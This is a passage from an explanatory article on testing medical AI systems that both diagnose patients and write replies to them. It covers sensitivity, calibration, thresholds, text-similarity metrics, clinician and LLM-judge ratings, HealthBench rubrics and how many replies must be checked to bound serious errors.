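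Training the tasks one after another avoids conflicting gradients within a step, but a later task can overwrite an earlier one. When Bhat and colleagues trained on emotions first, the score for mental health problems reached 0.682 after the mental health stage, then fell to 0.626 after the sentiment stage. When they trained on mental health first, the score rose from 0.739 to 0.762 over the later stages, but that is a gain of ten correct posts out of 425, which is within the margin of error. The stages also differed in length, with up to ten epochs for mental health and three for each of the other tasks, so the results don't isolate the effect of order. The CLSGen experiment gives a clearer reason for caution about order in a joint model, because finishing with a long stage of classification alone risks destroying the model's ability to reply.

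## Testing the diagnosis

A clinic needs to know how often a joint model's diagnoses are wrong, and whether the errors are mostly missed cases or false alarms. Testers usually check one condition at a time. They run the model on people whose diagnosis doctors have already established, and count how often the model's diagnosis matches the doctors'.

### Missed cases and false alarms

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Both figures start from the true diagnosis, which a doctor looking at a new flag doesn't have. The doctor wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. The positive predictive value, or precision, measures this as the share of flagged people who have the condition.

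Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the condition. Suppose a health service tests 10,000 people with a model that has 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity.

| | 5% prevalence | 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 500 | 5,000 |
| True alarms | 450 | 4,500 |
| Missed cases | 50 | 500 |
| False alarms | 950 | 500 |
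| Share of alarms that are right | 32% | 90% |

At 5 percent prevalence, two in three of the model's alarms are false, even though it distinguishes patients from healthy people as well as it does at 50 percent. Research datasets often contain about as many patients as healthy people, but a service that screens the public sees mostly healthy people, so precision on a balanced dataset is a poor guide to precision in use.

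### Ranking and calibration

A classification head outputs a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold above which the software raises a flag. Sensitivity and specificity both depend on that threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can be calculated without choosing one. It is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

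AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but surgeons who followed it would treat even the women at highest risk as safe.

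AUROC does not measure calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives patients a 68 percent probability of pneumonia, about 68 in 100 of them have it. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women, but there were 23 percent more cancers than its probabilities predicted.

A model can become miscalibrated when prevalence changes, even if the model itself stays the same. In the table, a flag means a 90 percent chance of disease in one population and a 32 percent chance in the other. A model that learned its probabilities in the first population will overstate the risk in the second. Developers can often correct this by fitting a simple adjustment to data from local patients. The adjustment doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it can't correct poor ranking.

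Testers often summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They group people by the model's stated probability, find the gap between the average probability and the observed share with the condition in each group, and average the gaps. If 70 of 100 people given a probability of 0.9 have the condition, and 20 of 100 people given 0.2 do, the gaps are 0.2 and 0 and the error is 0.1. The result depends on how testers draw the groups, and it doesn't show whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk. Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting observed against predicted risk instead.

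### A good ranking that misses most deaths

Yoon and colleagues' joint model for predicting death within 30 days of leaving hospital has an AUROC of 0.859. At the default threshold of 0.5, its recall is 0.14, so it missed 86 of every 100 patients who died. Of the patients it flagged, 56 percent died.

These figures are compatible because deaths were rare. When most patients survive, even a perfectly calibrated model gives few patients a probability above 50 percent, so a threshold of 0.5 catches only the most obvious cases. Yoon and colleagues also tried the threshold that gave the best F1 score on a separate set of notes, which raised recall only to 0.16. A lower threshold would find more of the deaths but also produce more false alarms. The evaluation measured ranking, classification and agreement with the text, but not calibration, so it is unknown whether the probabilities are accurate.

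A small convolutional network, an older and much simpler classifier, reached an AUROC of 0.858 on the same task. The difference between its score and the joint model's is smaller than the variation between the small network's training runs. The joint model scored higher on deaths within 90 days, at 0.857 against 0.836. The small network cannot write explanations, but a hospital that wants only the 30-day risk would gain almost nothing from the 8-billion-parameter model. These results all come from discharge notes, which clinicians write in medical language after days of observation. A patient's messages contain far less information, so the scores are no guide to how well the models would diagnose from dialogue.

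### Setting the threshold on medical grounds

Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should follow from the harm of each kind of error. If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should act at a probability of 10 percent, because it then accepts up to nine false alarms for each case it finds. The model gave the woman with the cough from the first section an 8 percent probability of a blood clot. Pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis, but a clinic that investigates clots from 5 percent upwards would still send her for tests.

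The same reasoning gives a measure of whether a model is worth using, called net benefit. For n patients and a threshold t, it is

net benefit = (true alarms / n) − (false alarms / n) · t / (1 − t)

With a threshold of 10 percent, ADNEX, which has an AUROC of 0.91, flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer and 164 of the 460 without. Its net benefit at that threshold is 414/894 − (164/894) · (1/9), or 0.44. This is only slightly better than the 0.43 from using no model and giving all 894 women the more extensive operation.

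F1 has no comparable link to harm. It also does not count the people the model correctly does not flag, and a model with the right probabilities can score lower on it than a model with wrong ones. Of the 32 measures that Van Calster and colleagues reviewed, only F1 failed both of their criteria. Most studies in this field still report it, often as the main result.

### Depression in recorded interviews

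*AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on interviews with about 550 American adults. Each person answered five questions about their previous day and about good and bad experiences, speaking for up to three minutes per question. The reference diagnoses came from the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM, in which an interviewer works through the official criteria for each disorder.

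Neither GPT-4.1 Mini nor Llama-3-8B would be much use as a screening tool for depression. GPT-4.1 Mini, without any training on the task, was right 86.5 percent of the time but found only 28.4 percent of the people with depression. The published scores imply that about 14.5 percent of the participants had depression, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 85.5 percent of the time. Llama-3-8B made the opposite error. It found 94 percent of the people with depression but also flagged about nine in ten of those without it, which brought its overall accuracy down to 22 percent.

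The study's abstract reports "up to 89% accuracy and 98% recall" for post-traumatic stress disorder, but these figures come from two different models. The model with 89 percent accuracy had a recall of 28.6 percent, and the one with 98 percent recall had an accuracy of 25 percent.

RoBERTa, an encoder that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned with a small classification head, had a better balance for depression, with a recall of 0.786 and an accuracy of 0.64. They tested it on people whose interviews were not in its training data. The recall figures are consistent with a test group of 14 depressed people, 11 of whom RoBERTa identified. Three or four different classifications would have changed the ranking of the fine-tuned models.

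### A head, a label token or a stated probability

Software can get a probability from a classification head, from the probabilities of the label tokens, or by prompting a language model to state one in words. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these signals are not interchangeable, because a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

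In *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2025) directly compared classification heads with label tokens. They fine-tuned each model twice, once to write "AD" or "Healthy" as its next token and once with an added head. The data were machine-transcribed recordings of 237 people describing a picture. Neurologists or certified specialists had diagnosed 122 of them with cognitive impairment. The researchers trained on 116 people, chose settings on another 50 and tested on 71.

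| Model | Label token, AUROC | Label token, F1 | Head, AUROC | Head, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Llama 8B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Llama 70B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| MedAlpaca 7B | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The label token did better in four of the five models, likely because a new head has to learn everything from 116 transcripts, whereas the language head already has useful weights from pretraining. The exception is MedAlpaca, a model trained on medical text, and Taherinezhad and colleagues suspect it had trouble producing the label tokens. With only 71 people in the test, small differences in the table mean little. The label-token version of Llama 8B correctly identified 28 of the 35 impaired people, a sensitivity of 80 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 64 to 90.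 None of these models also had to write replies, so the results may differ for a joint model.

The share of flags that are right also depends on prevalence. Llama 8B wrongly flagged 6 of the 36 healthy people, and 82 percent of all its flags were right. Taherinezhad and colleagues estimate that 11 percent of older Americans have dementia. At that prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only 37 percent of its flags would be right.

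Token probabilities can also mislead. Software usually rescales the label probabilities to add up to 1, so if the model gives "depression" 0.03 and "healthy" 0.01, the user sees a 75 percent probability of depression, although the model put 96 percent of its probability on other words. The wording of the prompt can also shift the result. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, reports that mentions of brain scans raised the average probability of depression for both depressed people and healthy controls. Such a shift can make the probabilities badly calibrated while barely changing how people are ranked.

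Diagnoses that take several tokens to write are harder to score. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrongly diagnosed "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which it wrote in five tokens. The model had very low confidence in the first token, "Ant", but the rest were easy to predict from it, and the average token probability was 0.754. For example, if the first token has a probability of 0.1 and the other four have 0.95 each, the average is 0.78, but the probability of the whole name is only 0.08. A joint model with a single special token for each condition avoids this problem.

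Ren and colleagues compared 27 ways of measuring a model's confidence on 583 medical cases, revealing each case in six steps. With Llama-3.1, one token-based measure correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on cases from medical licensing exams (0.98) but much less on two sets of doctor-patient dialogues (0.51 and 0.43). Confidence that the model stated as a number from 0 to 100 did better on the dialogues (0.87 and 0.90). These correlations compare average confidence with average accuracy over the six steps, so they show whether confidence rises as the model learns more about a patient, but not whether diagnoses given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Stated confidence was also better than the other methods at separating right from wrong diagnoses on the dialogues, but it did this poorly on the exam cases.

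The order was different on the mortality task, where the trained head had an AUROC of 0.859, a vote over ten generated labels 0.746 and a stated probability 0.660. But only the head had learned from the 34,759 training notes, which may explain much of its lead. The three scores were closer together, at 0.946, 0.938 and 0.903, on a task of checking claims against research abstracts, where the untrained model was already competent. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better, even for identical answers. A developer therefore has to test the exact signal the clinic will use, on the kind of conversation the clinic will receive.

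### The same words, a different label

A classification head gives essentially the same probability each time it processes the same conversation. When a model writes its diagnosis as text and the software samples the tokens at random, the diagnosis can change from one run to the next.

Dhingra and Nichols (2026), in *AI Caretaker*, tested a voice assistant for people with dementia. For each statement, a single call to GPT-4o mini returns a spoken reply, an emergency flag and a severity score from 0 to 100. An investigator read 12 short scripts aloud, ten times each. The system flagged the opening line "I don't feel good" in seven of ten runs. It flagged "I feel lonely" in all ten runs of one script and in none of the ten runs of another, although both scripts began with that line and an empty memory. Random sampling would almost never produce this split, so something else probably changed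 between the two sets of runs, perhaps the version of the model on the provider's servers. Speech recognition also introduced errors into 64 of the 440 statements, which accounts for some of the variation.

On the clear-cut scripts, sensitivity was 86.7 percent and specificity 66.7 percent. Dhingra and Nichols counted an emergency as detected only if the system flagged every line of the script. Every emergency produced at least one flag, which would have been enough to alert a caregiver. All ten false alarms came from the script about loneliness, and their severity scores were very low, with a median of 10. Because the alert depends only on the flag, a caregiver would still have received a message each time. No patients took part, and the investigators themselves decided the right answers.

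Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick its most likely token, which reduces variation between runs but may not remove it. Taherinezhad and colleagues still saw slight differences between repeated runs. Taking a majority vote over five runs lowered Llama 3B's score on the validation set and raised it on the test set.

A model's overall score can also stay stable while its labels for individual patients change. When Yoon and colleagues had an untrained Llama write a label for each discharge note ten times, the F1 score barely changed between runs (mean 0.20, standard deviation 0.01), but a majority vote over the ten runs raised it to 0.29. Voting can help that much only if many patients received different labels in different runs. A tester should therefore count how many patients change label, as well as measure how much the overall score varies.

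### What a convincing validation needs

The result of any test depends on the reference diagnosis. Bhat and colleagues, for example, used posts from the SuicideWatch forum as a category, but posting there is not a clinical finding. Self-report questionnaires are closer to one, though Zhu and colleagues note that shame and faulty memory distort the answers. Diagnoses in ordinary medical records can be unreliable too. Zhu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 50,000 patients in which general practitioners recognised only 47 percent of depression cases. A model that reproduced those records perfectly would miss the same people. A structured interview by a trained clinician who hasn't seen the model's output is a much better reference.

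No patient must be in both the training set and the test set, because the model could then score well by recognising a person's job, family or turns of phrase. Developers can easily make this mistake when they cut long conversations into pieces or use each turn as a separate example. Zhu and colleagues cut up their conversations but divided the data by person, which prevents the problem. Their interviews also used the same five questions for everyone, which limits what a model can infer from an interviewer's choice of questions.

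Testing a model at another site can reveal whether it depends on one clinic's patients or equipment. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect Alzheimer's disease on different versions of the Pitt Corpus, the source of the recordings that Taherinezhad and colleagues used. They tested the models on the Lu corpus, an independent collection with the same picture task. Models trained on the smaller sets with cleaned-up sound scored highest on held-out recordings from their own set, but the model trained on the original noisy recordings did best on the Lu corpus, with an average F1 of 0.74 over patients and controls. Choosing the model with the highest score on its own set would therefore have meant choosing one that did worse on the Lu corpus. The Lu corpus has only 56 recordings, and these models analyse sound rather than text, so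 the result doesn't establish how a text model would transfer. Neither Taherinezhad and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested on an outside dataset.

Results for subgroups are equally scarce. Zhu and colleagues list 553 people in their demographic table, 431 of them white, and leave analysis by age, sex and race to future work. The test group included so few depressed people that sensitivity for each subgroup would have been calculated from a handful of cases. A developer who wants subgroup results has to plan for them when deciding how many patients to recruit.

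The threshold should be fixed before anyone sees the test results, because choosing it afterwards makes the model look better than it is. Even a threshold chosen on separate data may not transfer. On the claim-checking task, Yoon and colleagues tuned the threshold on 316 examples, and the F1 score on the test set fell slightly, from 0.860 to 0.853.

### Current reporting standards

The main standard for studies of this kind is STARD-AI, which Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) published as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. More than 240 people helped develop it, and it adds or changes 18 items from the 2015 version for diagnostic tests in general. According to *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, researchers should explain their choice of reference diagnosis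 and state which thresholds they set in advance. They should also report whether the condition is as common in their data as among the intended users, and how an outside dataset differs from the training data. Another item covers unclear results, which matter for generated diagnoses because the untrained Llama in the mortality study gave an unreadable answer for 19 percent of notes when asked for a probability.

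STARD-AI applies to tests for a condition that the patient already has. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* explains that TRIPOD+AI is the corresponding guideline for models that predict a later event, such as death within 30 days. Reviewers can judge how far to trust a published accuracy figure with QUADAS-3, a tool for assessing bias that was released in February 2026 and is based at the University of Bristol.

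A study can follow a reporting guideline in full and still describe a poor model, because the guideline governs what researchers disclose and sets no minimum accuracy. STARD-AI also covers only the diagnostic result, so its checklist has no item for the message that a joint model writes to the patient.

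## Testing the generated reply

Testers can check a diagnosis against the one that doctors established, but there is no single correct reply to check against. For the woman with the cough and the sore side, one good doctor might ask about her legs, another might ask whether she is short of breath, and a third might tell her to come in today. All three replies are reasonable but share hardly any words. Testers therefore either measure how similar the model's reply is to one doctor's, or have a clinician or another model judge it.

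### Perplexity, BLEU and ROUGE

Perplexity comes straight from the generation loss. For a doctor's reply of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(L_gen / N)

Perplexity is computed from the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in the doctor's reply, not from any text the model wrote. A model that gives each token a probability of 0.3 has a perplexity of 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Suppose the doctor's reply is "Do not take ibuprofen with your blood thinner", each word is one token, and the model gives "not" a probability of 0.3 and every other word 0.9. The perplexity is about 1.3, close to the best possible value of 1, yet a model that samples its words would write something other than "not" after "Do" 70 percent of the time.

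BLEU and ROUGE compare the model's own text with the doctor's. BLEU-2 is

BLEU-2 = B · √(p₁ · p₂)

where p₁ is the share of the model's words that also occur in the doctor's reply and p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words. B penalises short replies. It is 1 unless the model's reply has fewer words (m) than the doctor's (d), in which case it is exp(1 − d/m). ROUGE-1 also counts shared single words, but it takes into account how much of the doctor's reply the model covered. The version below is an F1 score, which balances that coverage against p₁.

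| Doctor's reply | Model's reply | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not take ibuprofen with your blood thinner. | Do take ibuprofen with your blood thinner. | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Do not take ibuprofen with your blood thinner. | Please avoid ibuprofen while you are taking your blood thinner. | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Chest pain like this can be serious. Please call an ambulance now. | Chest pain like this can be serious. Please call the clinic on Monday. | 0.68 | 0.72 |
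| Chest pain like this can be serious. Please call an ambulance now. | This can be a sign of a heart attack, so ring 999 immediately. | 0.20 | 0.24 |

In both invented cases, the dangerous reply scores far above the safe one because a single word or phrase makes it dangerous and the rest is a faithful copy.

The scores also depend heavily on how the reference is worded. In *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025), Tsai and Chen used BLEU and ROUGE to check whether a model had kept its medical knowledge after training on more comforting replies. One version of the model scored 27.3 on BLEU-1 against the doctors' original replies and 44.5 against the same replies after a language model had rewritten them in a soothing tone. The medical content was supposed to be the same in both, so most of the gap must come from the difference in tone.

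BERTScore is meant to fix this by comparing the vectors that a language model computes for the words, so that "avoid" can match "do not take". In *Understanding Clinical Cognitive Dialogues Using Large Language Models* (2026), Arumugam, Schumacher and colleagues had models predict what patients would say next in memory assessments. Two models tied for the best BERTScore (0.906), although one had about twice the BLEU score of the other (0.043 against 0.021). The researchers warn that none of these measures shows whether a reply is plausible or safe.

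### Replies from a fixed set

Limiting what the model can send makes its replies easier to test. In *Classification as Decoder* (2019), Shleifer, Chablani and colleagues did this for a primary care app that suggested replies to doctors. They sorted doctors' messages into 187 classes of interchangeable replies, such as the various ways to ask how long a symptom has lasted. A classification head picked a class, and the app suggested the message stored for it. Doctors compared the original doctor's replies in 775 conversations with these suggestions and with those of a model that wrote freely.

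| Compared with the doctor's reply | Written freely | Chosen from 187 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 56% | 71% |
| Different but better | 1% | 6% |
| Different but equally good | 25% | 11% |
| Different and worse | 18% | 12% |

The difference between 18 and 12 percent is too large to be chance in a sample of this size. But the free-writing model is from the GPT-2 generation, so its 18 percent can't be used to predict the rate for current models. The "worse" category also includes both clumsy questions and dangerous instructions.

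The fixed set offers less variety but more control. Doctors can read all 187 messages in advance and correct one when medical advice changes, without retraining anything. However, the classes covered only about a tenth of the replies in the data, and a stored message can't mention a drug that the patient has just named. Careful grouping also mattered. One person spent three hours making the 187 classes, while a 20-minute version with 40 classes and a fully automatic one with 897 both produced about 35 percent bad replies.

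Shleifer and colleagues also found that bad suggestions fell from 11 percent to below 2 percent when the app made suggestions only in the half of conversations where the model was most confident. A doctor can write the replies in the other half, but a system that talks to patients directly needs something else to send. Even if every message is approved in advance, the model can still pick one that is acceptable in itself but wrong for the patient, such as answering a report of chest pain with "Take care, hoping for the best."

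### Ratings by clinicians

Clinicians' judgement is the usual standard for free text. Testers have the model reply to a set of conversations and remove anything that identifies the source of each reply. The clinicians practise on shared examples, then score the replies independently. At least two clinicians score each reply so the testers can measure how well the clinicians agree.

The result of a human evaluation depends on what raters are asked. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), psychiatrists rated replies for accuracy, completeness and safety, with a safe reply defined as one without harmful recommendations. Under that definition, a reply that fails to send a suicidal patient to emergency care could count as safe and lose points only for completeness. In the D4 project, Yao and colleagues had people chat with their CPT model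 and a rule-based chatbot, then compare the two on fluency, comfort, resemblance to a doctor and engagement. CPT won slightly more often on all four, though the differences could be due to chance. Participants were not asked about safety, although CPT's reply about a suicide attempt could be read as proposing self-harm.

Clinicians can also disagree badly about the quality of a reply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies to invented mental health messages on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Values below 0.40 count as poor. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed.

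Part of the disagreement may be a statistical effect. The ratings typically differed from their average by only about half a point, and when most replies are of similar quality, there is little real variation to detect. But some of the disagreement was plainly about standards. On the scale for acknowledging the limits of AI, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 because they didn't explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging a 2 from the first and a 4 from the second gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's judgment.

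More concrete questions seem to help raters agree. In VERA-MH, a safety test for conversations about suicide, raters go through 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues had six clinicians apply it to 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.77, compared with only 0.15 for the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study. The items may not explain the whole difference, since all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and received feedback between rounds. They still disagreed about a quarter of the time, most often between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

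### Rubrics written by physicians

A rubric lists the points a good reply to a particular conversation should contain and the errors it should avoid. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, made grading with rubrics standard. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that the model being tested replies to the user's last message, another model (GPT-4.1) decides which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

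A rubric for the woman with the cough might give 8 points for telling her to see a doctor today, 5 for asking about breathlessness, 4 for asking about her legs and 3 for plain language. A reply that does everything except tell her to see a doctor would earn 12 of 20 points, or 60 percent. This kind of scoring lets minor merits make up for a major omission. ClinConsensus, a Chinese benchmark, instead counts a reply as adequate only if it meets enough of the criteria.

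Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 such judgements and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases, and in 25.8 percent when the criterion concerned emergency referrals. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained very little of the disagreement. Disagreement was more than twice as likely when the conversation lacked necessary information or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written test cases could therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because missing information accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation.

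A more serious weakness is that rubrics miss errors their writers did not foresee. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), Farrow, Li and colleagues took replies from OpenAI's o3 model and used another model to insert a single clinical error into each, changing nothing else. They scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. The most common result was a tie. In one example, a hundredfold overdose left the score essentially unchanged. Counting ties as half, the probability that the original scored higher was 0.60 on HealthBench, where 0.5 is chance level. It was close to 0.5 on HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor with about two criteria per question.

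Twelve clinical reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined a sample of these errors, and in about 80 percent of their verdicts they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses were among the errors that clinicians agreed were serious and rubrics caught least often. A physician writing a rubric can't list every wrong number a reply might contain, though they can list the advice it must include.

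Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each factual claim against search results. This method caught roughly three quarters of the inserted errors in 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55 percent of the original replies. Some of those flags may have been right, because nobody had verified the originals. Even so, a clinic using the method would have to investigate more than half of all replies.

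HealthBench Professional is an imperfect guide to a system that talks to patients because its questions come from clinicians. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI selected the benchmark's 525 cases from 15,079 conversations, and the best published score was 0.590, for ChatGPT for Clinicians. *Cura 1T* (2026), a paper by the developers of a medical model, later reported 0.662. Comparisons between such scores need care. Reply length can sway automatic grading, so *InclusionMed* (2026) adjusts for it. *MDIA* notes that the reference software keeps only the last user message, although 115 of the cases include a follow-up that refines the question. A model tested this way must answer without context that the rubric assumes.

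### Language models as judges

Clinicians are too slow and expensive to grade every version of a model, so most large tests now use a language model as the judge. Testers first have clinicians rate a sample of conversations, then give the judge the same conversations and instructions. If its ratings match the clinicians' closely enough, it grades the rest alone.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, September 2026), a test of mental health conversations, reports one of the closest matches between an automated judge and clinicians. Its GPT-4o judge gave the same answer as the clinicians' consensus on 94.2 percent of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4 percent. This doesn't show that the judge is better than a clinician, because a consensus of three or more people is less erratic than any one of them and so is easier to match. The researchers also used the same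 151 transcripts to calibrate the judge and to check it. The hardest judgement was the severity of suicide risk, on which clinicians agreed 65.7 percent of the time and the judge matched their consensus 77.5 percent of the time.

Bentley and colleagues made a fairer comparison by treating their judge as one more rater alongside the individual clinicians. Agreement stayed almost the same, at 0.76 compared with 0.77. But when the clinicians' consensus rated a chatbot's behaviour as having high potential for harm, the four judges they tried gave the same rating only 77 to 85 percent of the time. Each judge was also very consistent when it rated the same conversations again, so repeating the test would not reveal most of these misses.

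Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge flagged at least 91 percent of the dialogues that experts considered harmful, but its chance-corrected agreement with them was only 0.33 to 0.39. The sample consisted of dialogues designed to be unsafe to varying degrees. A judge that calls nearly everything harmful has high recall in such a sample, even if it can barely recognise a harmless reply.

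Judges may also be better at assessing some qualities than others. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues compared four judges with human experts on 10,000 replies. The judges' rankings of the models were more consistent with the experts' on guidance (0.85 to 0.95) than on safety (0.26 to 0.69). The judges also overrated empathy by 0.6 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The experts gave every model at least 4.4 out of 5 for safety, so the models differed little on that measure. The low consistency on safety is therefore weak evidence that judges can't recognise unsafe replies, but it gives no reason to trust them to do so.

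Adding more judges may not help. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tested replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, a single judge slightly outperformed a jury of several models. Better criteria may help more. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a benchmark in which judges were about 27 percent more accurate with expert-written criteria than with model-written ones.

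### Why a good average can hide a dangerous model

Suppose two models each write 200 replies. The first scores 90 on every reply. The second scores 91 on 199 replies and 0 on the last, which tells a patient with a heart attack to rest. The second model has the higher average, at 90.5.

Vowels and colleagues ran mental health tests on 125 configurations of 33 models, using 200 simulated patients, most of whom were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or drugs. Overall scores ranged from 81 to 99 out of 100, but scores for handling risk ranged from 52 to 96, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. Nearly all the models were supportive and recognised that something was wrong. They differed most in whether they asked the questions needed to explore the risk, and scores for this went as low as 22.

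A missing question is easy to overlook because the reply can still be warm, fluent and correct in every sentence. In half of the 90 conversations that Bentley and colleagues simulated, the judge found that the chatbot had failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or in danger. It found only two in which the chatbot gave information about suicide methods. The starting model for Cura 1T also lost points on HealthBench mainly by leaving out required content. Raters are more likely to notice such gaps if clinicians decide what a reply must contain before anyone reads it. Rubrics are good at catching omissions, while fact-checking can only test the claims a reply makes.

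An average can also rise while some replies get much worse. One round of training raised Cura 1T's score on HealthBench Professional from 0.503 to 0.601, but lowered it by 0.252 on the cases that got worse. Part of that drop is due to chance, because those cases were chosen for having got worse. The developers still undid that round because of the drop.

Sampled replies also differ between runs, just as sampled diagnoses do. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the best models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but that their worst-case performance was a third lower. If a model gives a dangerous reply to a certain message 5 percent of the time, a single test run will miss the problem 95 percent of the time. Testers would need 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

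Counting serious errors is more useful for safety than averaging scores. VERA-MH partly follows this approach by basing the rating on each of its five dimensions on the worst behaviour in the conversation, so later kindness can't cancel out a missed warning.

### How many replies to check

Serious errors may be so rare that a test finds none. If a fraction p of all replies contain a serious error, the probability of finding none in n randomly chosen replies is

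(1 − p)ⁿ

If testers find no failures in n independently sampled replies, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate p is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Replies checked, no serious errors found | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even if testers find no serious errors in 300 replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, or 100 serious errors a day for a service that sends 10,000 replies daily. A single error among the 300 raises that upper limit to about 1.6 percent. To bring it back to 1 percent, testers would need to check about 475 replies in total without finding another.

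The calculation assumes that the raters recognise every serious error. If they catch only 80 percent, the limit for 300 replies rises from 1 to 1.25 percent. It also assumes that the replies are independent, but replies from the same conversation tend to share mistakes, so 300 replies from 30 conversations carry less information than 300 from separate ones. Running the same 30 conversations ten times has a similar drawback, because it shows how much the replies vary but not how the model would handle other patients.

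The limit on the failure rate applies only to the mix of patients in the sample. If one conversation in 100 is an emergency, a random sample of 300 contains about three emergencies. Even if the model handles all three correctly, it could still fail in as many as 63 percent of emergencies. To show that it fails in fewer than 1 percent of them, testers need about 300 emergencies with no failures. They need about 300 more conversations, also with no failures, for each other group of patients for whom they want the same assurance.

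## Checking whether the reply agrees with the diagnosis

Testing the diagnosis and the reply separately does not show how the two combine for a single patient. The diagnosis can be right or wrong and the reply safe or unsafe, which gives four cases. In these invented examples, the man is having a heart attack, the first woman has pneumonia, and the other two women each have a blood clot in the lung.

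| | Safe reply | Unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | Woman labelled "pneumonia": "Please come in today so that a doctor can examine you." | Man labelled "heart attack": "That sounds like a pulled muscle. Rest and see how you feel tomorrow." |
| Wrong label | Woman labelled "bronchitis": "Sudden pain when you breathe in needs checking. Please go to hospital now." | Woman labelled "bronchitis": "This should clear up in a week or two. Drink plenty and rest." |

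The man with the heart attack is easy to overlook because his case passes a test that checks only the diagnosis, and a nurse who sees only the label may assume he is on his way to hospital.

Label-reply agreement is how often the diagnosis and the reply imply the same clinical judgement. It does not measure safety, because a reply can agree with a wrong diagnosis, as it does for the woman who is told to rest. *Exposing and Addressing Cross-Task Inconsistency in Unified Vision-Language Models* (Maharana, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) defines a consistency score for models that process images and text, which likewise ignores whether the answers are correct. One model preferred a caption about a cat eating a rabbit, then answered "bird" when asked what the cat was eating, which counts as inconsistent. Choosing the same wrong animal both times would have counted as consistent, so the paper reports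 accuracy alongside consistency.

### Right diagnosis, unsafe advice

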